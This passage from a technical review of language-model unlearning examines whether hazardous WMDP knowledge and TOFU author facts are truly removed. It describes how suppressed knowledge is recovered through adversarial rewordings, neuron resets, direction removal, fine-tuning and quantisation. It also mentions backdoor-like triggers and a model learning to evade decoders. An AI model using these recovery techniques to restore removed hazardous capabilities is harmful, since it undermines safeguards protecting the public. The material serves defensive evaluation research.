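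Lizzo and Heck conclude that the knowledge is concentrated in a few layers, but this doesn't fully explain why fewer edits led to more forgetting. The edits in the other layers must have partly undone the forgetting, and it isn't clear why.

Lower accuracy on the forget set isn't always better, either. One speech experiment removed a random tenth of the recordings from a model that identifies speakers. When the edit used SVD and selected layers, accuracy on those recordings fell from 94.4 to 16.5 per cent. A model retrained without them would probably still recognise most of the voices from the same speakers' other recordings, so the edit seems to have removed too much.

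This edit has no further effect beyond 8 to 10 directions. That number doesn't measure how many directions the knowledge occupies or how hard it would be to recover.

### Dropping the small directions or strengthening them

Spectral Saliency Unlearning, a method by Bai and colleagues, also discards the small singular values. It decomposes the combined gradient of the forget and retain losses at every training step, whereas SEMU decomposes only the forget gradient, and only once.

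When the forget and retain gradients are combined, a small singular value can be a sign that they conflict. Suppose the forget gradient has size 3 in some direction and the retain gradient has size 2.9 in the opposite direction. The combined gradient has size 0.1 there, although both losses depend strongly on the direction. A small step along it helps one goal and harms the other. Bai and colleagues prove that if either gradient is large in a direction whose singular value is small enough by comparison, the two gradients must oppose each other. The argument doesn't apply to SEMU, which chooses its directions from a gradient with no retain term. A singular value can also be small because few examples involve the direction, as with a rare detail. Dropping the direction then protects that detail from unlearning.

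In the experiments, keeping most of the directions worked best. Bai and colleagues added their method to SalUn and unlearned a random tenth of CIFAR-10. They scored each version by its average distance from a retrained model over four measures, including accuracy on the forgotten images and on the test set:

| Share of directions kept | Average distance from the retrained model (percentage points) |
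|---|---|
| 10% | 1.86 |
| 30% | 1.32 |
| 50% | 1.23 |
| 70% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1.15 |

SalUn alone scored 1.21. The differences between 30 and 90 per cent are about as large as the variation between runs, so the clearest result is that keeping only the top tenth of directions does harm. These percentages count directions, whereas SEMU's threshold is based on squared size, and a few directions can account for most of the squared size.

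In November 2026, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, took the opposite approach and gave every direction the same weight. If a layer's gradient is UΣVᵀ, an ordinary gradient step changes the weights in proportion to UΣVᵀ. Their step drops Σ:

W_new = W − η UVᵀ

Here η is the step size. If the gradient has singular values of 10, 5, 2 and 1, the first direction makes up 77 per cent of the squared size of an ordinary step. It makes up 25 per cent of a spectral step, the same as each of the others. A spectral step is not a low-rank edit, because it uses every direction in the gradient.

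This step comes from limiting how much the layer's output may change. In the language models studied, most weight matrices receive inputs that the network has scaled to a standard size. The largest singular value of a weight change then determines how far the change can move the output for any such input. If the user caps that value, the step that lowers the loss fastest, to a first approximation, reaches the cap in every direction, which gives UVᵀ. AdamW, the usual optimiser, instead roughly caps the change in each weight, without accounting for how the weights work together.

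An exact decomposition at every step would be too slow for a large model, so Choi and colleagues use three existing optimisers that approximate it. One of them, Muon, repeatedly applies a formula that replaces each singular value σ with 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. This moves all the values towards 1 without computing the singular values themselves. For example, 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

The spectral step improved the trade-off for gradient difference, NPO and RMU, but by very different amounts. On WMDP with Zephyr, ordinary NPO lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 63.9 to 51.2 per cent, while spectral NPO lowered it to 40.9 per cent and kept a slightly higher MMLU score. Ordinary RMU lowered it to 30.8 per cent and spectral RMU to 30.3. On one TOFU task, spectral RMU had the same overall score as a retrained model, 0.74, and Choi and colleagues call the two indistinguishable by their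 metrics. But the overall score combines three others, including privacy, on which the unlearned model scored 0.85 and the retrained model 1.00.

Choi and colleagues also tested relearning by having each model unlearn a tenth of TOFU, then fine-tuning it on a random tenth of the forgotten examples. Throughout fine-tuning, they measured how easily the model could complete a forgotten answer from its opening words. With all three objectives, the spectral version had recovered less by the end than the AdamW version, and spectral NPO stayed close to a model that had never seen the forgotten data.

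This is some evidence that spreading the edit over many directions makes it last longer. But Choi and colleagues compared their step with AdamW, not with an edit confined to the largest directions, so the benefit may come from treating each weight matrix as a whole. They also used TOFU, whose newly inserted facts may be easier to remove permanently than knowledge from pretraining.

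## Testing removal without changing the weights

Most evaluations of unlearning don't include the fine-tuning test that Choi and colleagues ran. Instead, the experimenter questions the edited model or inspects its probabilities and activations, without changing the weights. These checks take fewer resources than fine-tuning. For a model that stays on a company's servers, the prompt-only checks also cover most of what an outsider can do. The table lists the checks roughly from weakest to strongest. A model passes a check if the experimenter finds no sign of the target.

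| Check | What a pass means | What a fail means |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | The model can't or won't answer this question in this format, or it can't answer anything | The knowledge is still easy to reach, if the score is clearly above guessing |
| Reworded question | The suppression doesn't depend on one wording | The model still holds the answer, unless it could have guessed it |
| Examples in the prompt | Demonstrations don't restart the behaviour | The ability survived, unless the examples gave the answer away |
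| Indirect question | The model can't derive the fact by the routes tested | Either the fact or the facts that imply it remain |
| Probability of each answer | The model no longer prefers the right answer to the alternatives offered | The model recognises the answer, even if it would never write it |
| Reading of activations | This particular reading found nothing | The model still computes the answer internally, unless the reading tool learned it during its own training |

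A benchmark score near guessing is weak evidence that a capability has been removed, because a broken model also scores near guessing. In the comparison by Ju and colleagues, RMU, gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO all ruined Zephyr. The last three lowered its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 24 or 25 per cent, but they also left its MMLU accuracy between 23 and 27 per cent, so the models were close to guessing on both benchmarks.

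### Rewording the question

A Microsoft Research blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026), drew attention to the second check. The experiments behind the post are from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors and then tried six ways of making the model forget some of them.

Two of the six methods add material to the prompt without changing the weights. Their scores for forgetting were low when the model had to forget two authors (0.27 and 0.41, where 1 matches a retrained model) and below 0.01 when it had to forget twenty. Gupta and colleagues therefore stress-tested only the other four: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, a method related to NPO that also rewards a plausible alternative answer.

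A second language model wrote the test prompts. It used eight kinds, including role-play, claims of authority, hypothetical framings and passages to complete. When a prompt failed, it rewrote the prompt and tried again. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak. Testing 40 questions about two authors with all eight kinds of prompt gave 320 results for each method.

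| Method | Score for forgetting | Leaks, average of all eight kinds | Leaks, multiple choice | Leaks, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| No unlearning | not reported | 87.5% | not reported | not reported |

SimNPO gets a near-perfect score despite a leak rate of 75 per cent, partly because the score comes from a statistical test that can detect only large differences with 40 questions. The score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to prepared answers to plain questions, whereas the adaptive prompts tested what the model could be led to reveal.

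The leak rates don't measure what share of the knowledge survived, because there is no rate to compare them with from a model that never learned about the authors. Such a model would sometimes guess right. In the paper's main example, SimNPO's model gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from the name. Rewriting the failed prompts also gives a model several more chances to guess right.

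The automatic judge also made mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and agreed with it on seven. In two of the other three cases, the judge counted a wrong answer the model had invented as a leak. For example, the model named an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer. In the third, the judge missed a correct answer.

But when asked how another author's parents had influenced his writing, NPO's model reproduced a 27-word reference answer exactly, which guessing can't explain. So some information did leak, but the amount is uncertain because the baseline is missing.

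Some rewordings recover much less than others. Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them plainly. Only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95 per cent) shared enough wording with the true answer to count as leaks. This doesn't show that unlearning removed the models' ability to answer questions about the authors in German or Hindi, because the comparison has no figure for the original model. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned the facts in English may never have been able to state them in Hindi.

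One method's results are also a weak predictor of another's. Across the 320 matched tests, the correlation between two methods' leakage scores ranged from about zero to 0.29, so the methods often protected different questions.

### Examples in the prompt, and the effect of format

Language models learn tasks from examples placed before a request, so such examples can restart a behaviour that unlearning only made less likely. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) tested this on a method that resembles NSRU but takes its protected directions from closer to the target.

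Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU) starts from pairs of requests in the same field, one hazardous and one benign, such as attacking a piece of software and checking that a patch for it works. It decomposes the model's activations on the benign requests, without subtracting the mean, and protects enough leading directions to cover 95 per cent of the activations' squared size. It then trains a LoRA edit on hazardous text, using a capped form of gradient ascent. As in NSRU, the edit acts only outside the protected directions.

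OBU edits only the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. Across four open-weight models, the protected directions took up an average of 8 per cent of the dimensions there. This is encouraging because protecting the retain set seemed to leave AlphaEdit too little to edit in the LACUNA experiments. However, the target may still lie outside the directions that OBU can edit.

OBU cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B complied with from 17.9 to 1.5 per cent. Ronchetti then put one legitimate scientific exchange in front of each harmful request. With this addition, the original model complied with 37.4 per cent of the requests and the edited model with 15.8 per cent. The edit still more than halved compliance, although the added exchange raised the edited model's rate about tenfold.

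Ronchetti also built a version of OBU that needs no training. It finds the leading directions of the hazardous activations and subtracts them from the weights in one step, again sparing the protected directions. This version lowered accuracy on WMDP's computer-security questions only from 41.1 to 39.1 per cent in Gemma 3 4B, and from 38.4 to 31.5 per cent in Granite 4.2 3B. Gemma's WMDP score on its own suggests that OBU did almost nothing, whereas Qwen's compliance rate suggests that it removed nearly all of the hazard. These two results come from different models and different versions of OBU, so the test format can explain only part of the gap.

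To comply with a request, the model has to go along with it and write out an answer, which the gradient ascent in the trained version of OBU discourages, whereas to score on WMDP it only has to recognise the right option. OBU may even protect some of the knowledge that WMDP tests, because the questions deliberately cover topics close to the dangerous material, and OBU shields benign knowledge of those topics.

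The WMDP results should count for more than the compliance figure in judging whether the knowledge was removed. A model that scores 39 per cent where guessing gives 25 must hold some of the knowledge, however it responds to open-ended requests. The compliance figure is useful to a company worried about what its model will write for an ordinary user.

In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, multiple choice produced the fewest leaks of all eight kinds of prompt, so it is not always the more sensitive format. A developer has to test both formats, and on more than one model. With Gemma, even the trained version of OBU lowered compliance on the paired requests only from 30.6 to 23.3 per cent.

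### Reaching a fact through other facts

A model that can't state a fact may still be able to work it out. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley in the Harry Potter novels. If unlearning removes the fact that they are siblings but the model still knows that Arthur is the father of both, it can infer the removed fact. Questions that require a model to combine facts in this way are called multi-hop questions.

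Wang and colleagues define a stricter goal, deep unlearning, which covers the chains as well. Let u(t) be the model's confidence in a fact t after unlearning. Deriving the target through a path P requires every fact on it, so the path is only as strong as its weakest fact:

C(P) = the smallest u(t) among the facts t on P

If the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father but only 0.2 that he is Ginny's, this path has a confidence of 0.2. Unlearning is deep if the confidence of the target and of every known path to it is at or below a threshold γ.

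As the dual-use objection predicts, this makes the model lose harmless facts. Ron and Ginny also share a mother, so breaking the path through Arthur isn't enough. Wang and colleagues search for paths by questioning the model and by decoding names from its intermediate layers. They then choose a set of facts to remove that includes at least one from every path, picking the set in which the original model had the lowest total confidence.

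They tested this on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, using only relations from the novels that each model demonstrably knew. When they removed only the target facts, the models could still reliably infer them from the facts that remained. This is some of the experimental evidence that the dual-use objection lacked. But the test covered family relations, where one step of logic gives the answer, so it doesn't show that a model could rebuild a laboratory protocol as easily.

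*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares how much unlearned knowledge can be recovered on direct and multi-hop questions. For gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and two other methods, more knowledge was recovered on the multi-hop questions in most of the models tested. The paper attributes this to the methods mainly suppressing the direct route to a fact while leaving the relations around it almost unchanged.

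A failure on this check is harder to interpret than a failure on a direct question. The weights may still hold the fact, and the indirect question may have got around the suppression. Or the fact may be gone and the model may have inferred it from other facts, which a model retrained without the fact could also do. Both failures are equally harmful to someone whose private address is disclosed, but they need different remedies. The developer needs a better edit in the first case and a larger forget set in the second.

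### Ranking the answers

All the checks so far depend on what the model writes or which letter it picks. A more sensitive check is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each possible answer. Suppose the right answer gets a probability of 2 per cent and each of three wrong ones gets 1 per cent. The model will almost never write the right answer, but it still ranks that answer above the wrong ones.

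In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which Anthropic published on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models from which other researchers had tried to remove WMDP's computer-security knowledge. They found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The figures that follow come from a detailed account of the results on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

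The researchers tested 23 unlearned models in two formats. In the usual format, where the model picks a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25 per cent. In the second format, the researchers dropped the letters and compared the probabilities of the answers themselves. Here, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first more than half the time on the questions each had answered correctly before unlearning.

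Shone and Dunlap looked for the cause in individual neurons. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by the neuron's activation. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, which showed what unlearning had changed. The news account describes two patterns.

The first is disrupted computation, in which text about computer security causes a disturbance early in the model, so the later layers receive scrambled input. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular kind of input. The methods that looked most successful in the letter format belong to this group.

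Two such methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the activations on security questions in one shared direction. When the researchers removed only that direction, the models ranked the right answer first on 72–84 per cent of questions, up from 32–47 per cent. Before the removal, the models would have passed the probability check by the "more often than not" standard, even though they still held much of the knowledge.

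RMU had shown the same pattern two years earlier. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described how the method floods the model's hidden state with "junk" when the subject is hazardous. Removing the junk mostly restored the model's coherence and recovered a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. The rest may be gone, or the cleaning may have been imperfect.

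The second pattern is blocked output. After gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and a method called TAR, the right answer still seems to form in the middle layers, but the last layers suppress it. These methods do this crudely, by raising the activations of neurons that are active on all text to between 3 and 50 times their former level, and to hundreds of times in TAR's case.

In several of the models, the researchers reset a few dozen neurons, out of about 460,000, to their state before unlearning. Some of the suppressed answers then ranked first again. The reset is unlikely to have worked mainly by putting the knowledge back, because the companion study found that facts are spread across many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, deleting one meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons. A few dozen neurons can hardly contain the answers to many different questions, but they can suppress all of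 those answers.

These results are strong evidence that the knowledge was not removed from the 14 models, or by K-FADE and CUT. The probability check found less knowledge in the rest, but the success with K-FADE and CUT is a reason to doubt that it was removed there either. Ranking can also mislead, because a model can prefer the right answer for its length or style. Its score should therefore be compared with that of a model that never studied the subject, rather than with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

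### Reading the activations

If unlearning only blocks the output, the answer should still be present in the activations. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* how a model can hold an answer internally without any trace of it in the output.

The last step of a language model multiplies the final hidden state R by a matrix W, the decoder, to get one score for every token, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent, and so do scores of 7 and 6. So if moving R along some direction v raises all scores equally, whatever the model stores along v does not affect the probabilities.

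Let ε measure how far the decoder is from ignoring v completely, so that ε = 0 means it does. Let S be the sensitive answer, Z the token the model produces, C the preceding text, and μ_S the average position along v for a given answer. Under some assumptions about noise in the hidden state, Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

The left side is the information that the output gives about the answer, and it goes to zero as ε does. The lower bound on the information about S in the hidden state doesn't depend on the decoder. The output can therefore reveal nothing while the hidden state contains as much information as before. The proof shows that this is possible, but experiments are needed to determine whether it happens with actual unlearning methods.

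Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new decoder for each layer of an unlearned model. They used one part of the forget set to train it to produce answers from that layer's activations, then tested it on the other part. They recovered substantial information on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP from models whose unlearning appeared successful from their outputs. For example, the correct answer to one question about a news article is 2005. Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and SAM, a method designed to resist relearning, answered 2004, 2000 and 2001, respectively. A decoder attached three layers before the end gave 2005 for all three models.

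Earlier tests used simpler probes that only had to pick the right option, and RMU looked robust by that measure. A decoder that writes whole answers can find more of the knowledge left in the model, but it can also learn more from its own training. Testing it on held-out questions only partly solves this problem, since one question about an author can give clues to another. The cleanest control is to train the same decoder on a model that never saw the material.

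Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, arrives at a different result with a method borrowed from police work. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto does this with multiple-choice options. On questions that a model is known to answer correctly, let x be the activation at the last token of an option. The method computes one direction:

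w = average over known questions of (x for the right option − average x for the wrong options)

For a new question, it projects each option's activation onto w and takes the option with the highest value as the one the model recognises.

When Dingeto instructed eight models to give wrong answers, the readout still picked the right option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models couldn't answer. Its accuracy was 0.85 on a model trained to answer wrongly unless given a trigger. The direction seems to affect the model's choice, because adding it to the activation of a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B pick that option 19 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions.

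After RMU and NPO, the readout fell to the level for questions whose answers the model had never known, most completely after RMU. Dingeto interprets this as the difference between a model that won't answer and one that can't. He counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, but doesn't claim that fine-tuning couldn't restore it.

For RMU, disrupted computation is a better explanation than erasure. The readout relies on the same activations that RMU disturbs, so it would detect no signal whether or not the weights still held the answer. The LessWrong experiment showed that much of the answer comes back once the disturbance is removed. Gupta and colleagues also got RMU's model to leak more often than any other, which would violate Dingeto's criterion, although they tested on invented authors and he tested on WMDP.

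The evidence on NPO is less clear. Dingeto found nothing with a readout, but Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered answers with decoders. The experiments used different models and mostly different data. The tools also differ, since a single direction can miss an answer that the model now represents in another way, while a decoder trained on the edited model's own activations can adapt to the change. Shone and Dunlap's finding that answers still form in NPO's middle layers favours the decoder result.

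These cases suggest that a well-controlled reading can show that a model still holds the answer, but cannot show that the answer is gone, because another reading might find it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that the field cannot yet certify, for any unlearned model, that the knowledge has been removed and not just hidden.

A reading also becomes less useful as a test once developers train against it. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose such training in a method called PARS, which trains the model, as it unlearns, to prevent decoders at several layers from extracting the answer. On TOFU this cut leakage over 64 sampled answers by 82.7 per cent. But the model may have learned to evade that type of decoder, and Dingeto warns that training a model to obscure its recognition can make his readout fail too. On the question with the answer 2005, the decoder attached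 to the PARS model produced "2 Silicon Valley techies", whereas a model that had never read the article would more likely have guessed a year.

Good behaviour under questioning can be a misleading sign that a capability has been removed. On three models, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that the unlearning methods with the best behavioural results allowed the most recovery under fine-tuning.

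## Testing removal by fine-tuning the model again

Fine-tuning is a stricter test than prompting because it can remove whatever blocks an answer, whereas a prompt has to get around it. *BLADE* (2026), which unlearns with a low-rank edit, held up well on TOFU against reworded questions, jailbreak prompts and adversarial suffixes found by computer search, but it did worse when an attacker could fine-tune the model on the original forget data. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found that brief fine-tuning restored lost knowledge in models whose general performance had collapsed during unlearning, although jailbreak prompts, examples in the prompt and rounding the weights did not.

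However, if the fine-tuning data contain the answers, a model that had lost them would learn them again, so its recovery wouldn't show that unlearning had left them in place. Earlier researchers counted how many steps or examples recovery took, but Deeb and Roger point out that nobody had a reliable baseline for how many would indicate removal.

### Separating relearning from learning

In 2024 Deeb and Roger proposed a test that never shows the model the facts on which it is scored:

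1. Collect facts that the model knows, none of which helps anyone guess another.
2. Split them at random into two sets, T and V.
3. Unlearn both sets.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T only.
5. Measure its accuracy on V.

T gives no clue to the facts in V, so fine-tuning on T can't teach them. If accuracy on V rises substantially, the weights must still have held those facts, and training on T must have undone a block that covered both sets. As a control, the experimenter also fine-tunes on T a model that never learned either set. If that model improves on V, the cause is practice with the question format or hints that leaked between the sets. With invented birthdays, the control model never scored more than about six points above guessing.

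For knowledge from pretraining, Deeb and Roger used the dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP from which they had filtered overlapping questions. T held 628 facts and V held 157. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences, then fine-tuned and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. Their measure was:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning)

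The original model gets the same fine-tuning because practice with the format could raise its score too. By this measure, recovery was at least 88 per cent for all three methods tested. The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because both accuracies include lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60 per cent and the unlearned one 52.8 per cent, the recovery rate is 88 per cent. But guessing alone would score 25 per cent, so the original model is 35 points above chance and the unlearned one is 27.8 points above, or 79 per cent as far.

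Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25 per cent, accuracy on the unlearned dates was still high after fine-tuning.

They also considered that a model might hide each fact separately, in which case uncovering T would leave V hidden. To check, they taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98 per cent correctly. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the model certainly still held the facts. The other birthdays served as the retain set. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the unlearned birthdays and 82 per cent on the others. The fine-tuning test raised accuracy on the unlearned ones to 83 per cent. Deeb and Roger still expect the test to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, so although a high score on V shows that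 facts remain, a low score doesn't prove that they are gone.

In May 2026 Xiao and colleagues published results from the same test on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Target | Original accuracy | RMU: after unlearning | RMU: after fine-tuning on T | MLP breaking: after unlearning | MLP breaking: after fine-tuning on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, computer security | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
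| Dates of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

Fine-tuning restored 90 per cent of what RMU had removed on computer security, measured on questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The smallest recoveries in the table were about 60 per cent, for RMU on biology and MLP breaking on dates. RMU had lowered the biology model's MMLU score by almost 20 points, so some of the knowledge that didn't return may have been lost to general damage.

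*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found similar gains on the same model, 27 points for RMU and 30 for Adaptive RMU, averaged over biology and computer security. It also found two reasons why a small gain can be misleading. Some versions of the model had hardly changed during unlearning, so they had nothing to regain. Others recovered little because their general ability had collapsed.

### Recovery from data that doesn't contain the answers

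The T/V test gives the attacker part of the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could succeed with only public text on related subjects. They used unlearning to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and computer security from a model, then fine-tuned it on general background paragraphs, based on public articles, that did not directly answer any test question. A language model graded the model's written answers to 70 WMDP questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after fine-tuning on the background text, which was close to the grade before unlearning.

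Part of this rise may come from restored fluency. Gradient ascent had degraded the model's writing, and the grader rewarded relevant answers, so any coherent answer would score better. The experiment also lacked a control model that had never learned the material.

The same researchers tried unlearning with LoRA. Zephyr's grade fell from 5.92 to between 1 and 1.67, depending on the objective, and fine-tuning raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2. They conclude that a LoRA edit is easier to reverse because LoRA trains so few parameters, which would be a problem for low-rank methods in general. The grades don't establish this, because they are lower than the 6.2 reached by fine-tuning after unlearning with all the weights.

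A smaller experiment suggests why fine-tuning on related text can restore unlearned material. Hu, Fu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, unlearned the lists, and fine-tuned the model on extracts that stopped at "Anthony". The longest fine-tuning run restored the pair in every test if it had occurred seven times in the lists, in 23 per cent of tests if it had occurred three times, and in none if it had occurred once. Unlearning had made both names less likely without removing the association between them.

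It is less clear how the fine-tuning text has to be related to the target. Results on the BLUR benchmark suggested that text closer in topic to the target restores more of what was unlearned. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found two flaws in that comparison. The text sets differed in size, so the model was trained more on some than on others, and recovery rose and fell during a run, so a single measurement could miss the peak. When they trained the same amount on every set and used the peak recovery from each run, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as passages about Harry.

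Yoon and colleagues found that sentence form mattered more than topic in restoring forgotten names. They made a model forget the full names of some of TOFU's authors, then fine-tuned one copy on other questions about those authors and another on questions that asked for different authors' names in the same wording as the forget set. Fine-tuning on the same wording consistently restored more of the forgotten names. In one comparison, after unlearning by gradient ascent, it restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the forgotten authors restored none, even though they contained the names. Paraphrasing the forget set into varied sentence forms before unlearning reduced the recovery.

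### An exact control in image classifiers

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. The retrained model served as a control, which language-model experiments usually lack. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 atypical pictures of airplanes from CIFAR-10. They chose atypical pictures because a model can recognise ordinary ones even when it has been retrained without them.

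The retrained model classified about half of the atypical pictures in the forget set correctly, and several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100 per cent after methods such as random relabelling and Circuit Breakers, while the retrained model stayed at about 50 per cent. The fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten pictures, so the extra accuracy must have come from something the original training had left in the weights. Recovery was somewhat weaker when they replaced the retain set with test pictures that the model had never seen.

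They then looked for properties of the weights that predict relearning. One is the distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The models that relearned most easily had the smallest distances.

The other predictor is linear mode connectivity. The experimenter mixes the two sets of weights,

θ(m) = (1 − m)θ₀ + mθᵤ

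and measures accuracy as m goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the two models are linearly connected. If it drops in between, a barrier of high loss separates them. There was a barrier between the original and the retrained model, although both had started from the same random weights. There was none between the original and a model unlearned with SCRUB, which pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original's and relearned easily. One plausible explanation is that fine-tuning can move a connected model back towards the original without passing through weights that do badly on the retain set.

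How far the weights moved predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than whether there was a barrier. One method created a barrier but kept the weights close to their original values, and it resisted relearning less well than two methods that moved them far. One of those two added random noise to every weight, and the other rewarded distance directly. The most resistant models also had the lowest test accuracy.

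A large distance can simply mean that the model is broken. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, therefore examine which weights moved. Because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input, fine-tuning on texts for which the input is almost zero hardly moves the weight. A change should therefore survive fine-tuning on retain data if it affects weights whose inputs are active on forget texts and quiet on retain texts. Their score for this is:

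FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

D contains the squared change in every weight. F is large for weights that matter more on forget texts, and R is large for weights that matter more on retain texts. Each entry of F is the weight's absolute value times the ratio of its input's size on forget texts to that input's size on retain texts. R uses the inverse ratio.

Across 30 unlearned models, the amount relearned had a rank correlation of −0.78 with FRAG and −0.36 with distance, where −1 would be perfect prediction. Without the models that Chen and colleagues made with their own pruning method, which follows the same principle as FRAG, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. FRAG separates selective edits from diffuse ones well, but it hardly distinguishes between diffuse methods such as RMU and NPO.

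### Accidental reversal

Accidental reversal can take very little fine-tuning. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed in one set of experiments. Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of fine-tuning data on TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B. Their score measures how readily a model completes the forgotten answers:

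| Model | Before fine-tuning | After retain data | After forget data | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the retain set only | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |

After gradient ascent and NPO, fine-tuning on the retain data restored more of the forgotten answers than fine-tuning on the forget data did, even though the retain data contain none of those answers. Gradient ascent had also reduced the model's usefulness score to 0.20, and fine-tuning on the retain data raised it to 0.60. Repairing this general damage apparently also restored the forgotten answers.

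Quantisation can reverse unlearning without any training. It stores each weight with fewer bits so the model runs on cheaper hardware, and at 4 bits a weight can take only 16 values. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has changed a weight from 0.31 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so the change disappears. A change from 0.34 to 0.36 survives because it crosses a midpoint, but most changes much smaller than the spacing are lost. *QUAIL* (2026) found that quantisation recovered more than 80 per cent of the unlearned knowledge in some settings.

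Methods designed to survive quantisation have had mixed results. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes its method as robust, but at 4 bits the model's score on MUSE questions about the forgotten news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8. Its score on the forgotten books fell. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes LoRA, on the theory that confining the edit to a few directions makes the individual changes large enough to survive rounding. Even if the theory is right, fine-tuning may still undo the edit.

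Quantisation is also an unreliable test. It had almost no effect on the forget-set accuracy of Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers until it was coarse enough to break them. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that quantisation recovered little about invented people's postcodes and other personal details. But after unlearning by gradient ascent with a retain term, they recovered up to 97 per cent of the forgotten postcodes by choosing the least likely letter or digit at each position. This worked because unlearning had pushed the right characters to the bottom of the ranking.

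### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues classify unlearning by whether fine-tuning reverses it and whether it damages what the model should keep:

| | Forgotten knowledge returns | Forgotten knowledge stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Retained abilities survive unlearning | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, non-catastrophic (the goal) |
| Retained abilities collapse | Reversible, catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

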